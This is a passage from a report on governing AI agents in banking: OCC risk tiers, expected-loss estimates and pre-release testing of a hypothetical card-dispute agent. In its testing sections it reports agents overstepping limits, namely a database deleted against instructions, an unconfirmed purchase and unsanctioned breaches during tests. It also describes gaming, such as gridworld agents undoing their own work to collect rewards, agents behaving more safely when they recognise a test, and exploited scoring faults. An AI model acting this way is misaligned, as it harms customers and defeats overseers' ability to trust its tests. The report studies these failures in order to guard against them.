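They sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard each is to undo. The order runs from reading data through drafting, internal notes, letters to customers, card blocks and payments to changing access rights and creating further agents. This order is a useful start but does not measure loss. Payments rank above card blocks because a bank can lift a block, yet in the running example a wrong block costs $5,000 on average and a wrong refund at most $500.

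A profile also lists conditions the agent must meet. If it fails any of them, the bank cannot issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance. This rule would catch an agent that is 98% accurate but wrongly blocks accounts. Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early.

The evidence behind a profile depends on its level. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without testing the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. An approver should check the level first, because a Level 1 profile records only what the bank believes it has deployed.

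Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. He and two co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks and has an interest in banks adopting such a format. The paper is a working draft. The format does not cover fairness, the adequacy of cybersecurity or compliance with the law, and it records which controls a bank has chosen but not whether they are strict enough.

### Who should own an agent

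Banks disagree more about which department should check agents than about whether to check them. The strongest argument for the model risk team is that it already exists. It has an inventory, and its validators can delay a launch and are independent of the people who build the systems. It also validates the fraud score that the dispute agent relies on, so one team would see how an error in the score leads to a wrong block.

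Much of the team's method carries over to agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's mapping of model risk management, reviewing a model's design becomes reviewing how the bank contains the agent, and effective challenge becomes independent red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. They consider red-teaming a partial fit because real attackers adapt to the bank's defences.

The argument for treating an agent as an operational and technology risk is that it does harm through what it can access and change, whereas a scorecard does harm through a bad estimate. Banks have long controlled which employees may issue refunds, up to what amount, and who must approve changes to live systems. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's permitted actions correspond directly to these existing controls. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) likewise advises banks to assess AI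 tools by the data and systems they can access, the actions they can take and the harm they could cause. Validators trained in statistics may not know how to check whether a credential gives access to too many accounts.

Each of these arrangements misses faults that the other would find. Security staff could confirm that the dispute agent is authorized to refund up to $500 and never exceeds that limit, but miss that it wrongly rejects thousands of honest claims. Validators could confirm that it judges claims well but overlook a credential that lets it edit the standard letter for every customer.

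An opinion article in American Banker argues that every existing governance function, including procurement, legal, audit and compliance, must adjust to machines that act without being asked. Nagaraj and Lee go further and propose a separate owner for each kind of harm. The treasury would set the limit on financial loss, the head of information security the limit on data exposure, and the compliance department the limit on rule breaches. Only a bank-wide risk committee could trade one limit against another, and it could not trade limits on irreversible harm.

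When teams divide the work of reviewing an agent, they can miss risks that no one team was assigned. Security might check that the agent blocks only cards, and validators that it picks the right card 99.9% of the time. If each team assumed that the other had considered the cost of errors, neither would work out that ten wrong blocks a month cost $50,000. The American Banker article suggests a simple test for this, which is whether the bank could name the person accountable for each agent in a critical process, "not the committee, not the function, the human", without making a phone call.

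Dividing the checks among teams therefore makes sense only if the bank keeps a single inventory of agents and gives each agent a single owner. For the dispute agent, the owner could be the head of card disputes, who bears the losses and can return the work to staff. Validators would test the agent's decisions, the security team would test its permissions, and the operations team would test the fallback. Internal audit would later check that all of this had been done. The model risk team could coordinate, since it already has the authority to delay a launch. In a small bank, three or four people may do all of these jobs.

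The owner should not set the risk tier alone, because a lower tier means less work and an earlier launch. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the business owner score the possible harm and that the chief risk officer or a deputy countersign the score.

### What banks have disclosed

Hsu and colleagues collect examples of how extensively companies use agents. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Stripe, a payments company, reports that it accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review. BNY has more than 125 AI uses in operation and a dedicated process for approving new releases. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms.

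In the DBS and Stripe examples, the agent's output goes to a person before it is used. An employee at DBS receives the credit draft, and an engineer at Stripe reviews the code. The dispute agent can issue refunds under $500 without going through anyone, so these examples offer little reassurance about it.

The BNY, DBS and Stripe numbers measure adoption. They do not cover which department owns the agents, how the companies tier them or how often they go wrong. They also do not come from a common survey, and companies tend to publicise successful projects. The argument for dividing the work therefore rests on reasoning about which faults each team would find, rather than on a comparison of banks that tried different arrangements.

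Much of the advice on inventories and tiers comes from law firms. Mayer Brown, for example, recommends writing an agent's limits into the vendor's contract, and it sells advice on such contracts. The recommendation is sensible, but a contract only helps the bank recover money or demand a repair, and does not stop the agent from blocking a card.

### The OCC's factors and tiers

Once the bank has recorded the agent and assigned it an owner, it can set the risk tier. The OCC bases its approach on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank hands over to the system.

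Its illustrative method has seven factors. Legal 500 names five: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and explainability. Summaries by Morrison Foerster and National Law Review suggest that the other two are the impact on customers and finances, and provenance, meaning who built the model and whether the bank depends on an outside supplier. Morrison Foerster also lists the scope of an agent's permissions and its links with other systems as matters a bank could consider.

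An output counts as explainable here if staff can trace it to reasons good enough to meet a legal duty, such as the duty to send rejected applicants a notice explaining why the bank refused them credit.

The OCC uses four tiers, and Tier 1 is the most critical. Readers who use these tiers alongside reliability profiles could confuse them with the scale that Hsu and colleagues use, where T4 is the most autonomous level.

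- Tier 1 (Critical) is for uses with a high impact on customers or finances in which the system is partly or fully autonomous. The OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions, and PYMNTS adds payment bots that act on their own.
- Tier 2 (High) includes AI-assisted underwriting and messages to customers that an agent initiates.
- Tier 3 lies between these uses and the lowest-risk tools.
- Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, such as internal tools that never touch customer data.

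National Law Review's summary of Tier 1 describes a high impact on customers or finances, while Jones Day's describes uses where such an impact is possible and the system has significant autonomy. Almost any agent that deals with customers could have some financial impact, so a bank that followed Jones Day's summary would put many more agents in Tier 1.

The factors can point to different tiers. The OCC compares a simple rules-based agent that can start payments with a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The agent is easier to explain because staff can read its rules, and it may have no outside supplier. It still belongs in a higher tier because a mistaken rule can send money to the wrong people before anyone checks the payment, while a bad draft has no effect until an employee uses it.

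### Estimating an agent's expected loss

A bank can use the factors to rank agents by risk, but not to estimate how large each risk is. For that, it can use Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach.

They build the probability from single steps. If an agent takes *n* actions that could do harm, and each does so with probability *h*, the probability of at least one harmful action is

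*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The dispute agent makes four changes per case. If each has a 0.025% chance of seriously harming the customer, *P* is about 0.1%, or one case in 1,000.

Severity depends on how much of the harm the bank can undo:

severity = full harm × (1 − *ψ*),

where *ψ* is the probability that staff notice in time, multiplied by the probability that they can then repair the harm. Suppose a wrongly blocked account costs $6,250 if nobody corrects it, staff notice in time in 40% of cases, and they can repair the harm in half of those. Then *ψ* is 0.2 and the severity is $5,000. Each error reaches one customer, which again gives an expected loss of $50,000 a month. If the bank doubled the share of errors it notices in time, the figure would fall to $37,500. For a letter that reveals another customer's purchases, *ψ* is close to zero, and quicker detection would save almost nothing.

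The bank can take some of these inputs from its own records. Complaint files and past compensation payments show how much it costs when an employee blocks a card by mistake. Staff can estimate the chance of noticing an error by running drills in which they plant one and time how long colleagues take to find it. Security staff can measure the agent's reach by counting the accounts that its credentials open. They should also count permissions the agent never normally uses, because an attacker who takes control of it would use them.

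The probability of a harmful action is the hardest input to estimate. Tests help, as do logs of proposals that reviewers rejected, but harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods. A bank that finds no harmful actions in 30,000 test cases knows only that the probability is unlikely to exceed one in 10,000. It can use that upper limit instead of assuming zero. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such inputs from real use as the central problem they leave unsolved.

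Multiplying averages can also understate the loss badly, since the same attack can raise all of the inputs together. Suppose 97% of cases are ordinary, with a 0.1% chance of harm, a severity of $5,000 and a reach of one account. The other 3% involve a fraudster who has found a weakness, with a 2% chance of harm, a severity of $8,000 and a reach of five accounts. The averages are 0.157%, $5,090 and 1.12 accounts, and their product is about $9 per case. Calculating the two groups separately gives

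0.97 × 0.001 × $5,000 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.02 × $8,000 × 5 ≈ $29.

The true figure is more than three times as high, and the attacks account for 83% of it. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, which also uses invented inputs, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. The worst 1 in 1,000 cases each cost at least 210 times as much as the average case.

They also object to putting every harm into dollars. There is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record or a breach of rules into dollars, so a single total hides a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters. A bank can reduce this problem by using dollars only for losses it can price and setting separate limits for the others. If the expected loss puts an agent in a low tier but one of its actions could do irreversible harm, the bank should base the tier on that harm.

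### Tiering three systems

The table applies most of the OCC's factors to the personal loan scorecard, a drafting assistant and the dispute agent. The drafting assistant, another invented example, uses a language model to write replies to customers' questions, and an employee edits and sends each one. The suggested tiers are a judgement based on the OCC's examples.

| | Scorecard | Drafting assistant | Dispute agent |
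|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Wrong advice on a loan | A poor draft that an employee should catch | Lost money or a card that stops working |
| Reversibility | An officer can disregard the score | Full, until the employee sends the reply | Low for letters, partial for refunds and blocks |
| Autonomy | None; an officer decides | None; an employee sends each reply | Acts alone within its limits |
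| Data | Income and credit history | Customer's question and account details | Transactions and account details |
| Explainability | Points for each fact | Employee can check the draft against the account | Requires a record of every tool call |
| Suggested tier | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The April 2026 guidance already covers the scorecard, but placing it on the same scale makes comparison easier. The scorecard fits Tier 2 because it assists an officer, much as in the OCC's example of assisted underwriting. It would move to Tier 1 if the bank used the score to accept or reject applicants instantly.

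Tier 3 is the safer choice for the drafting assistant because it sees account details. It would belong in Tier 4 if it wrote only internal notes without customer data. The dispute agent belongs in Tier 1 because it moves money and blocks cards without asking. It also writes to customers on its own initiative, which alone would put it in Tier 2.

Now suppose the bank lets the drafting assistant send its replies without an employee checking them. In this hypothetical example, it writes 20,000 replies a month, and one in 200 misstates a fee or rate, at an average cost of $100 if the customer relies on it. When employees check the drafts, they catch 95 of the 100 errors, and the other five cost $500 a month. Without the check, all 100 reach customers and cost $10,000 a month.

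The language model, its instructions and its error rate haven't changed, so an accuracy test would give the same result. But the expected loss is 20 times higher, and the assistant now sends messages to customers by itself, so it belongs in Tier 2. If it also drafted refund instructions and the bank let it carry them out, it would belong in Tier 1 with the dispute agent.

### How tiering goes wrong

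An agent's risk tier should depend on what it can access and change, but banks are most often tempted to score its technology. A questionnaire may ask whether a system uses a large language model, how many parameters it has or whether it learns from data. The drafting assistant then scores high, while a 20-line program that releases payments scores low. Crowell & Moring give the less obvious example of coding assistants and compliance tools, which look like productivity aids, though some can affect customer accounts or live systems.

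Averaging risk factors can hide a serious risk, even when the bank has chosen the right factors. Suppose it scores each of the OCC's seven factors from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). A simple payment agent might score 4 for consequence, reversibility and autonomy, and 1 for the other four. Its average would be 2.3, near the middle of the scale, because its clear rules and lack of sensitive data bring the score down even though it can send money irreversibly. A bank can avoid this by placing any agent with certain combinations of features, such as irreversible payments without approval, in a high-risk tier regardless of its other scores.

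A score that adds up an agent's tools would rate an agent with 50 harmless search tools as riskier than one with a single tool that moves money. To avoid this, Narayanan and Nagaraj weight each tool by its severity and cap the total, and they prove that under their formula the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. But the highest impact rating already assumes that nobody confirms the action, so their score counts autonomy twice.

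Splitting an agent into several entries can lower its tier without reducing its risk. A team might record the dispute agent as four systems, one to search for transactions, one to recommend a decision, one to issue refunds and one to write letters. The first only reads, the second only advises, and the third follows the second's instructions. No entry shows that the agent both decides on refunds and issues them. Hsu and colleagues would have the bank record the combined action and test the whole chain.

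A bank can also split an agent by volume. Suppose its policy requires a full review for any agent with an expected loss above $10,000 a month. If the bank records one agent as ten entries, each handling 1,000 disputes with an expected loss of $5,000 a month, none of them would require a full review, even though their combined expected loss is $50,000 a month. Entries that share an owner, a language model and a set of credentials should count as one agent unless the owner can show that they fail independently.

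Finally, a risk tier can become outdated. The OCC suggests that banks reassess a use when it changes materially, and Mayer Brown notes the OCC's example of a tool approved for internal research that is later used with customers or to influence decisions. An agent can also gain autonomy without any change to its software or settings, for example if the people who review its card blocks become so busy that they approve every one within seconds.

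A list of changes that require a new tier only helps when someone reports the change. To deal with unreported changes, Hsu and colleagues mention the option of having every approval expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. The bank could set the limit at 90 days for Tier 1 and a year for Tier 4. If the dispute agent's owner forgot to renew its approval, they would have to hand its 10,000 disputes a month back to staff, which gives them a strong reason to keep the entry up to date.

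## Testing an agent's actions before release

The dispute agent belongs in Tier 1, so the bank needs strong evidence of how it acts before letting it handle customers' money. Validators can gather this evidence by running the agent in a copy of the bank's systems, where its refunds move no real money and its letters don't reach customers. In every run, they check whether the agent settled the dispute correctly and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have.

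The OCC leaves the choice of tests to each bank. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework mentions several kinds, including red-teaming and tests in which a language model grades the results. Comparing the bank's records before and after each run is a good first test because it doesn't depend on the agent's report of its actions.

### The test procedure

1. Build a copy of every system the agent uses and fill it with invented customers. The dispute agent needs a payment system, a card system, a customer database and a letter service. The accounts should be as untidy as real ones, with joint holders, two cards in one name and customers who share a surname, because an agent is most likely to confuse accounts like these. The agent should have the same language model, instructions, tools and permissions as it will have in use.
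2. Write scenarios for ordinary, ambiguous and conflicting cases. In an ordinary case, a customer doesn't recognise an $80 charge and the shop has no receipt. In an ambiguous case, she has two $80 charges and doesn't say which she means. In a conflicting case, the shop sends a signed receipt and she sends proof that she was abroad that day. For each scenario, experienced staff write down the right decision and the changes the agent may make.
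3. Run each scenario several times, and restore the copy to the same starting point before every run.
4. Compare the records before and after each run. A program lists every entry that differs and removes those on the scenario's list of permitted changes. Anything left is an unlisted change.
5. Grade every unlisted change by its severity and by how far the bank could reverse it.
6. Decide on release by comparing the results with limits that the bank wrote down before the first run. If the bank waits until it has seen the results, it may be tempted to choose limits that the agent already meets.

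Hsu and colleagues would also test the agent with broken tools, outdated data, instructions hidden in outside material, and requests beyond its remit. They want the bank to record which situations the tests did not cover, so that an approver can see the gaps.

Each scenario needs its own list of permitted changes. The dispute agent may block the card named in a complaint, but if the complaint is only that a shop charged twice for one coat, blocking the card is a side effect. A test that used one list of everything the agent is ever allowed to do would not catch it.

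Some lists will be too strict because staff did not think of every acceptable way to settle a case. Validators can correct a list after a run, but they should keep the original on file and have a second person approve each correction. Otherwise the list may gradually expand to fit whatever the agent does.

The table grades some possible unlisted changes by the dispute agent.

| Unlisted change | Severity | Can the bank reverse it? | Grade |
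|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same note twice | Low | Yes | Minor |
| Blocks the customer's other card | Medium to high | Partly; she may already have missed a payment | Serious |
| Changes the customer's address | High | Partly; letters may already have gone to the wrong place | Serious |
| Sends a letter describing another customer's purchases | High | No | Prevents release |

### Measuring side effects

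The side-effects problem is older than today's agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it finish faster. Its designers asked only for a clean office and could never list everything the robot should leave alone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explains that most proposed solutions compare the world after the agent has acted with a baseline in which it did nothing.

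Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this comparison into a number. Their measure is the average loss of options. For every state the world could be in, they ask how much harder it has become to reach that state than it would have been in the baseline. In symbols,

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

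where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state and the sum covers every state *x* in the set *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If the quickest route reliably takes *N* steps, it is γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

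Suppose a customer's card is either active or blocked, and the bank either has or has not sent her a letter, which gives four possible states. The agent can block the card, unblock it or send the letter in one step each, but it cannot take the letter back. If the card starts out active with no letter sent and γ is 0.9, blocking the card scores 0.0475 and sending the letter scores 0.475. The letter scores ten times as much because it makes two of the four states permanently unreachable, while blocking the card only makes some states one step more distant.

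Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure for training. The agent's reward falls by β × *d*, where β sets how much side effects count. They tested it in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and found that the agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline, the state with which the world is compared. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish off the belt of a sushi restaurant to stop a diner from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be broken. A dispute agent with the same faults might stop a customer's unrelated payment to keep her balance unchanged, or reverse a refund after collecting the reward for it.

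Both faults disappeared when they compared each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They also had to follow both cases forward in time, because an action may cause damage later. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) still lists the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty weight among the main unsolved problems.

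A bank has good reasons to simply compare records instead. Krakovna and colleagues say that nobody can calculate their exact measure for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it needs the distance between every pair of states. A bank with 1,000 cards, each either active or blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so a harmless thank-you letter scores as badly as one that reveals another customer's purchases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, but a bank that knows which changes matter can list them instead.

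Choosing a baseline is also easier in a test. Nothing in the copied systems changes unless the agent or the scenario changes it, so validators can fairly compare the final records with the starting ones. If the scenario includes other events, such as a salary payment, they can run it once without the agent and use the resulting records as the baseline.

Record comparisons miss accounts that the agent only read and changes that it reversed before the end of the run, such as a ten-minute block on a card. Validators must also check the log of tool calls, which shows both. To catch delayed effects, they can keep the copied systems running for a simulated month. If the agent cancelled a standing order by mistake, the missed rent payment would then appear in the comparison.

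### Why the same scenario needs several runs

An agent can settle a dispute correctly one day and get the same dispute wrong the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents are inconsistent in this way. They had 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt each task in two sets five times. GAIA has 165 general tasks, such as searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings.

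Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more consistent, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of

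(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose a bank runs its dispute agent five times on each of 300 scenarios, and the agent fails 75 of the 1,500 runs. If it fails the same 15 scenarios every time, its consistency is 1. If it fails 75 different scenarios once each, its consistency is 0.84. The agent succeeds in 95% of runs either way, but in the first case the bank could send those 15 kinds of dispute to staff. In the second case, the agent is unreliable on a quarter of all scenarios, and running each scenario only once would have exposed about 15 of them.

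Every model tested had low consistency. From one run to the next, agents chose similar kinds of actions but varied their order. The order can matter a great deal for the dispute agent, because refunding a customer before reading the shop's evidence is a mistake even if the refund turns out to be right.

The agents coped well with deliberate faults in their tools. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused them more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. A bank should therefore write each scenario's complaint in several ways. For example, "I never bought this" and "this charge isn't mine" should lead to the same decision.

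Rabanser and colleagues also found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model, which is a concern for an agent that handles disputes. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall. To score safety, the researchers multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

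They leave this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for rare disasters. For example, if 12 of the dispute agent's 1,500 runs contain a violation, six of them low, four medium and two high in severity, its safety score is 0.996. That score looks nearly perfect, even though two customers in the test suffered serious harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as common in agents.

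The study covers only two sets of tasks, uses one software setup for each, includes no attackers, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Its results are good evidence that a bank should repeat its tests, but the bank cannot use them to predict how reliable its own agent will be.

Evidence from developers has limits too. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A bank should ask its supplier for any tests of destructive actions, such as deleting or overwriting records, and then repeat them with its own tools and permissions. Hsu and colleagues accept a supplier's results as useful evidence, but not as a substitute for testing the agent as the bank has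 configured it.

### The dispute agent's results

Suppose validators run 300 scenarios five times each, and the agent succeeds in 95% of the 1,500 runs. Twelve runs contain unlisted changes, and two of these changes are irreversible. The table breaks down these illustrative results.

| | Ordinary | Ambiguous | Conflicting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
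| Successful runs | 495 | 475 | 455 | 1,425 |
| Runs with unlisted changes | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Runs with irreversible unlisted changes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of real disputes | 90% | 8% | 2% | 100% |

#### Why 1,500 runs are not 1,500 independent tests

Five runs of one scenario share the same customer, complaint and evidence. If the agent gets the first run right, it will probably get the others right too, so each repeat adds less information than a new scenario would. Statisticians express this as an effective number of tests,

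*n*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of runs, *k* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the repeats are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 1,500 runs count. If they always agree, ρ is 1 and the bank has only 300 tests. With ρ at 0.5, it has 500.

The standard error of the 95% success rate is 0.6 percentage points with 1,500 independent tests, 1.0 points with 500 and 1.3 points with 300. The number of independent tests matters more for estimating rare harm. Even if no run had included a harmful action, the upper limit under the rule of three would be 20 harmful actions a month if the runs were independent, and 100 if repeats of a test always gave the same result.

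A bank that wants a better estimate of the overall error rate should therefore write more scenarios. Repeats are still worthwhile because they reveal inconsistency and take little work. A computer can rerun a scenario overnight, while an expert may need an hour to write a new one.

The mix of scenarios also affects the result. Validators included a much higher proportion of difficult cases than the bank receives, because those cases expose more faults. When each type of case is weighted by its share of real disputes, the agent's success rate is 98.5%, and it would make unlisted changes in about 27 cases a month. The unweighted results would lead the bank to expect 80 such cases a month.

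The test gives much better evidence that the agent has faults than that serious harm is rare. Irreversible changes occurred in 0.4% of the conflicting runs, and the bank receives about 200 conflicting disputes a month, so the same weighting suggests it might expect fewer than one such change a month. That figure is misleadingly low because the bank also receives 9,000 ordinary disputes a month, and 500 runs on ordinary disputes without an irreversible change cannot rule out 54 a month. If repeated runs of the same dispute always give the same result, they cannot rule out 270.

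#### The release decision

Suppose the bank decided in advance not to release the agent if any run contained an irreversible unlisted change. The agent fails despite its 95% success rate, and the approver should not let it work alone in its present form.

Validators then look for the causes. Suppose both irreversible changes occurred in one scenario, in which the shop had attached another customer's receipt by mistake. In two of the five runs, the agent copied details from that receipt into its letter. The ten reversible changes may also have only a few causes. If eight of them involve customers with two cards, the developers may need to fix only one fault to prevent all eight.

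After the developers change the agent, five clean runs of the failed scenario would be weak evidence that they had fixed the problem. An agent that still makes the mistake 40% of the time would pass all five with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Sixty clean runs would rule out an error rate above 5% for that scenario, at 95% confidence. Validators should also write new scenarios with other misplaced documents, in case the developers fixed only the example they saw, and rerun the full set, in case the change caused a new fault.

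If the bank does not want to wait, it could remove the agent's power to send letters and have staff send them instead. That would be a different deployment, so validators would need to test it before release, including whether the agent gives the wrong details to the staff who write the letters.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test that counts only harmful runs misses differences in risk between scenarios. An agent may complete five runs of each of two scenarios without causing harm, even though it would cause harm once in 50 runs of one and once in a million runs of the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use these differences to predict harm that a small test has not yet shown. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

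They estimate, for each input, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then look only at the inputs with the highest probabilities, because most of the danger usually comes from those. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one input in *n* reaches, they found that

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*⁻ᵃ,

where *c* and *a* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest inputs in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore shrinks the logarithm by the same factor.

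Suppose a bank tests the dispute agent on 1,000 scenarios that resemble real disputes. The agent takes a harmful action in 4.6% of runs of the riskiest scenario and in 1% of runs of the tenth riskiest. The natural logarithms of these rates are about −3.1 and −4.6, so the logarithm shrinks by a third from the tenth riskiest scenario to the riskiest. If it shrinks by another third when the number of disputes rises tenfold, from the 1,000 tested to the 10,000 in a month, it reaches −2.05. The riskiest dispute of the month would then have about a 13% chance of a harmful action.

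The bank can also add up the risks. A typical month would contain one dispute with a 13% chance of a harmful action, nine more with a chance of 4.6% or higher, and another 90 with a chance of 1% or higher. Together, these would produce at least 1.4 harmful actions a month on average. A bank that ran each of its 1,000 scenarios only once could easily have seen no harmful actions.

Jones and colleagues first tried to predict how likely a model was to reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. That margin is wide for a bank, which could expect one wrongly blocked account a month and get ten.

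They also studied harmful choices of action, which are closer to an agent's work. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of sets of instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. But the model was only answering questions, and it may behave differently when it has tools such as a payment system.

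The method has other weaknesses. A forecast that relies on ten inputs can change considerably if the bank happens to test a different set. Like the rule of three, the method also assumes that future inputs resemble those in the test. Measuring small probabilities also takes many runs. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each, at a minute per run, would take ten copies of the agent about a week. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are clearly not among the riskiest.

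A bank could use such a forecast to decide where to test more, or as a reason to delay a release. A low forecast would be a poor reason to approve an agent, because nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents in a bank.

### Testing beliefs, forecasts and decisions separately

If the dispute agent wrongly blocks a card, comparing the records identifies the error but not its cause. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, Dixon (2026) proposes that validators check each stage of an agent's decision separately. They should check its beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to facts it cannot observe, such as whether a thief has the card. They should also check its forecasts of what will happen next, its policy, or how it chooses an action, and whether its objective matches what the bank wants.

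For example, the dispute agent might estimate a 90% chance that a thief has the card, forecast another $400 of fraud if the card stays active, and therefore block it. To test its estimates of theft, validators could collect 200 scenarios in which the agent put the chance at 90%. They wrote the scenarios, so they can count how many involve a thief. The count should be about 180. If it is only 140, the agent overestimates the chance of theft, and changing the rule for blocking cards would not fix that.

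Dixon tested the proposal on historical market data, not on a system in use. A language model estimated the probabilities of five economic conditions, including a recession and a crisis. A separate program turned these probabilities into forecasts and chose a portfolio from nine investments. The test covered only 18 monthly decisions.

The agent earned the best return for the risk it took, although dividing the money equally would have earned more. It did much worse at judging economic conditions, putting the probability of a crisis at 55% on average when Dixon classified only a third of the periods as crises. This comparison is approximate because nobody can observe the true economic condition, so Dixon inferred it afterwards from market returns. He describes these checks as exploratory.

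The case study supports checking beliefs separately, because an agent with inaccurate beliefs still produced good results. But it offers little evidence that the method would work for the dispute agent. Dixon's language model only estimated probabilities, while other software made the decisions. In the dispute agent, one language model does both, and the probability it reports when asked may not be what led to its action. The bank could make the check more meaningful by requiring the agent to record its estimate before it can use the refund and card tools.

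### How tests go wrong

#### Unrealistic customers

An agent may ask the customer questions, so validators often need someone to play the customer. A second language model can do this cheaply, but it may be clearer and more patient than a real customer. Suppose the dispute agent succeeds in 98% of cases when the complaint states the amount, and in 85% when it doesn't. If 2% of simulated customers and 30% of real ones leave out the amount, the agent will fail in about 2.3% of cases in the test and 5.9% in use.

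To reduce this problem, the bank can compare simulated complaints with real ones for length, missing facts and number of messages. It can also ask experienced staff to tell the two apart. If they can do so easily, the simulated customers need more work.

The expected answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If an expected answer is wrong, an agent that gives the correct one is marked wrong, and it appears overconfident if it was sure. Validators should therefore read a sample of the failed runs before blaming the agent. Hsu and colleagues recommend investigating unusual successes too, since the agent may have found the expected answers or exploited a fault in the scoring.

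#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may detect signs that it is in a test, such as account numbers that run in sequence, customers who all joined the bank on the same day, or a system with no activity other than the dispute. If the agent acts more cautiously when it detects such signs, the test will overstate how safe it is in use.

To check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, validators can run the same scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the agent makes more unlisted changes in the realistic version, the bank should distrust its results from the artificial one. Finding no difference is only weak reassurance, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

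Validators can also have the agent propose actions on real disputes while staff settle them as usual. The cases are realistic, but the agent's proposals have no effect, so validators learn little about what it does after its own mistakes. This check can supplement runs in the copied systems but cannot replace them.

#### Tests that reach real systems

A test can do harm if the copy is not fully separate from real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or nearly two per affected run. A bank that reports only the number of affected runs can understate how much an agent did.

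An agent tested on card disputes isn't told to attack anything, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it would leave a test environment. The consequences could still be serious. If the test copy of the letter service were connected to the bank's live mailing system, the agent could send a stranger a real letter about an invented dispute.

The bank should give the agent credentials that work only in the copy, and it should block connections from the copy to anything outside. Before the first run, staff should try to reach the live systems using the agent's credentials. During the test, someone with the authority to stop it should watch the live systems. If the agent's test account appears in a live log, the bank should halt every run and treat this as a real incident, even if no customer has noticed.

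## Limiting what an agent can do

Testing cannot rule out every harmful action. Even after 30,000 clean cases, the dispute agent might wrongly block one account a month. A bank therefore also needs limits that hold when the agent is wrong. It can narrow the agent's permissions, cap each action and the daily total, and forbid some actions. It can also delay other actions before they become final, have a person approve them, and prepare ways to reverse them. Each limit has a drawback, usually more work for staff or slower service.

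Stockbrokers met a similar problem earlier, because trading software also acts faster than people can follow.

### The Knight Capital loss

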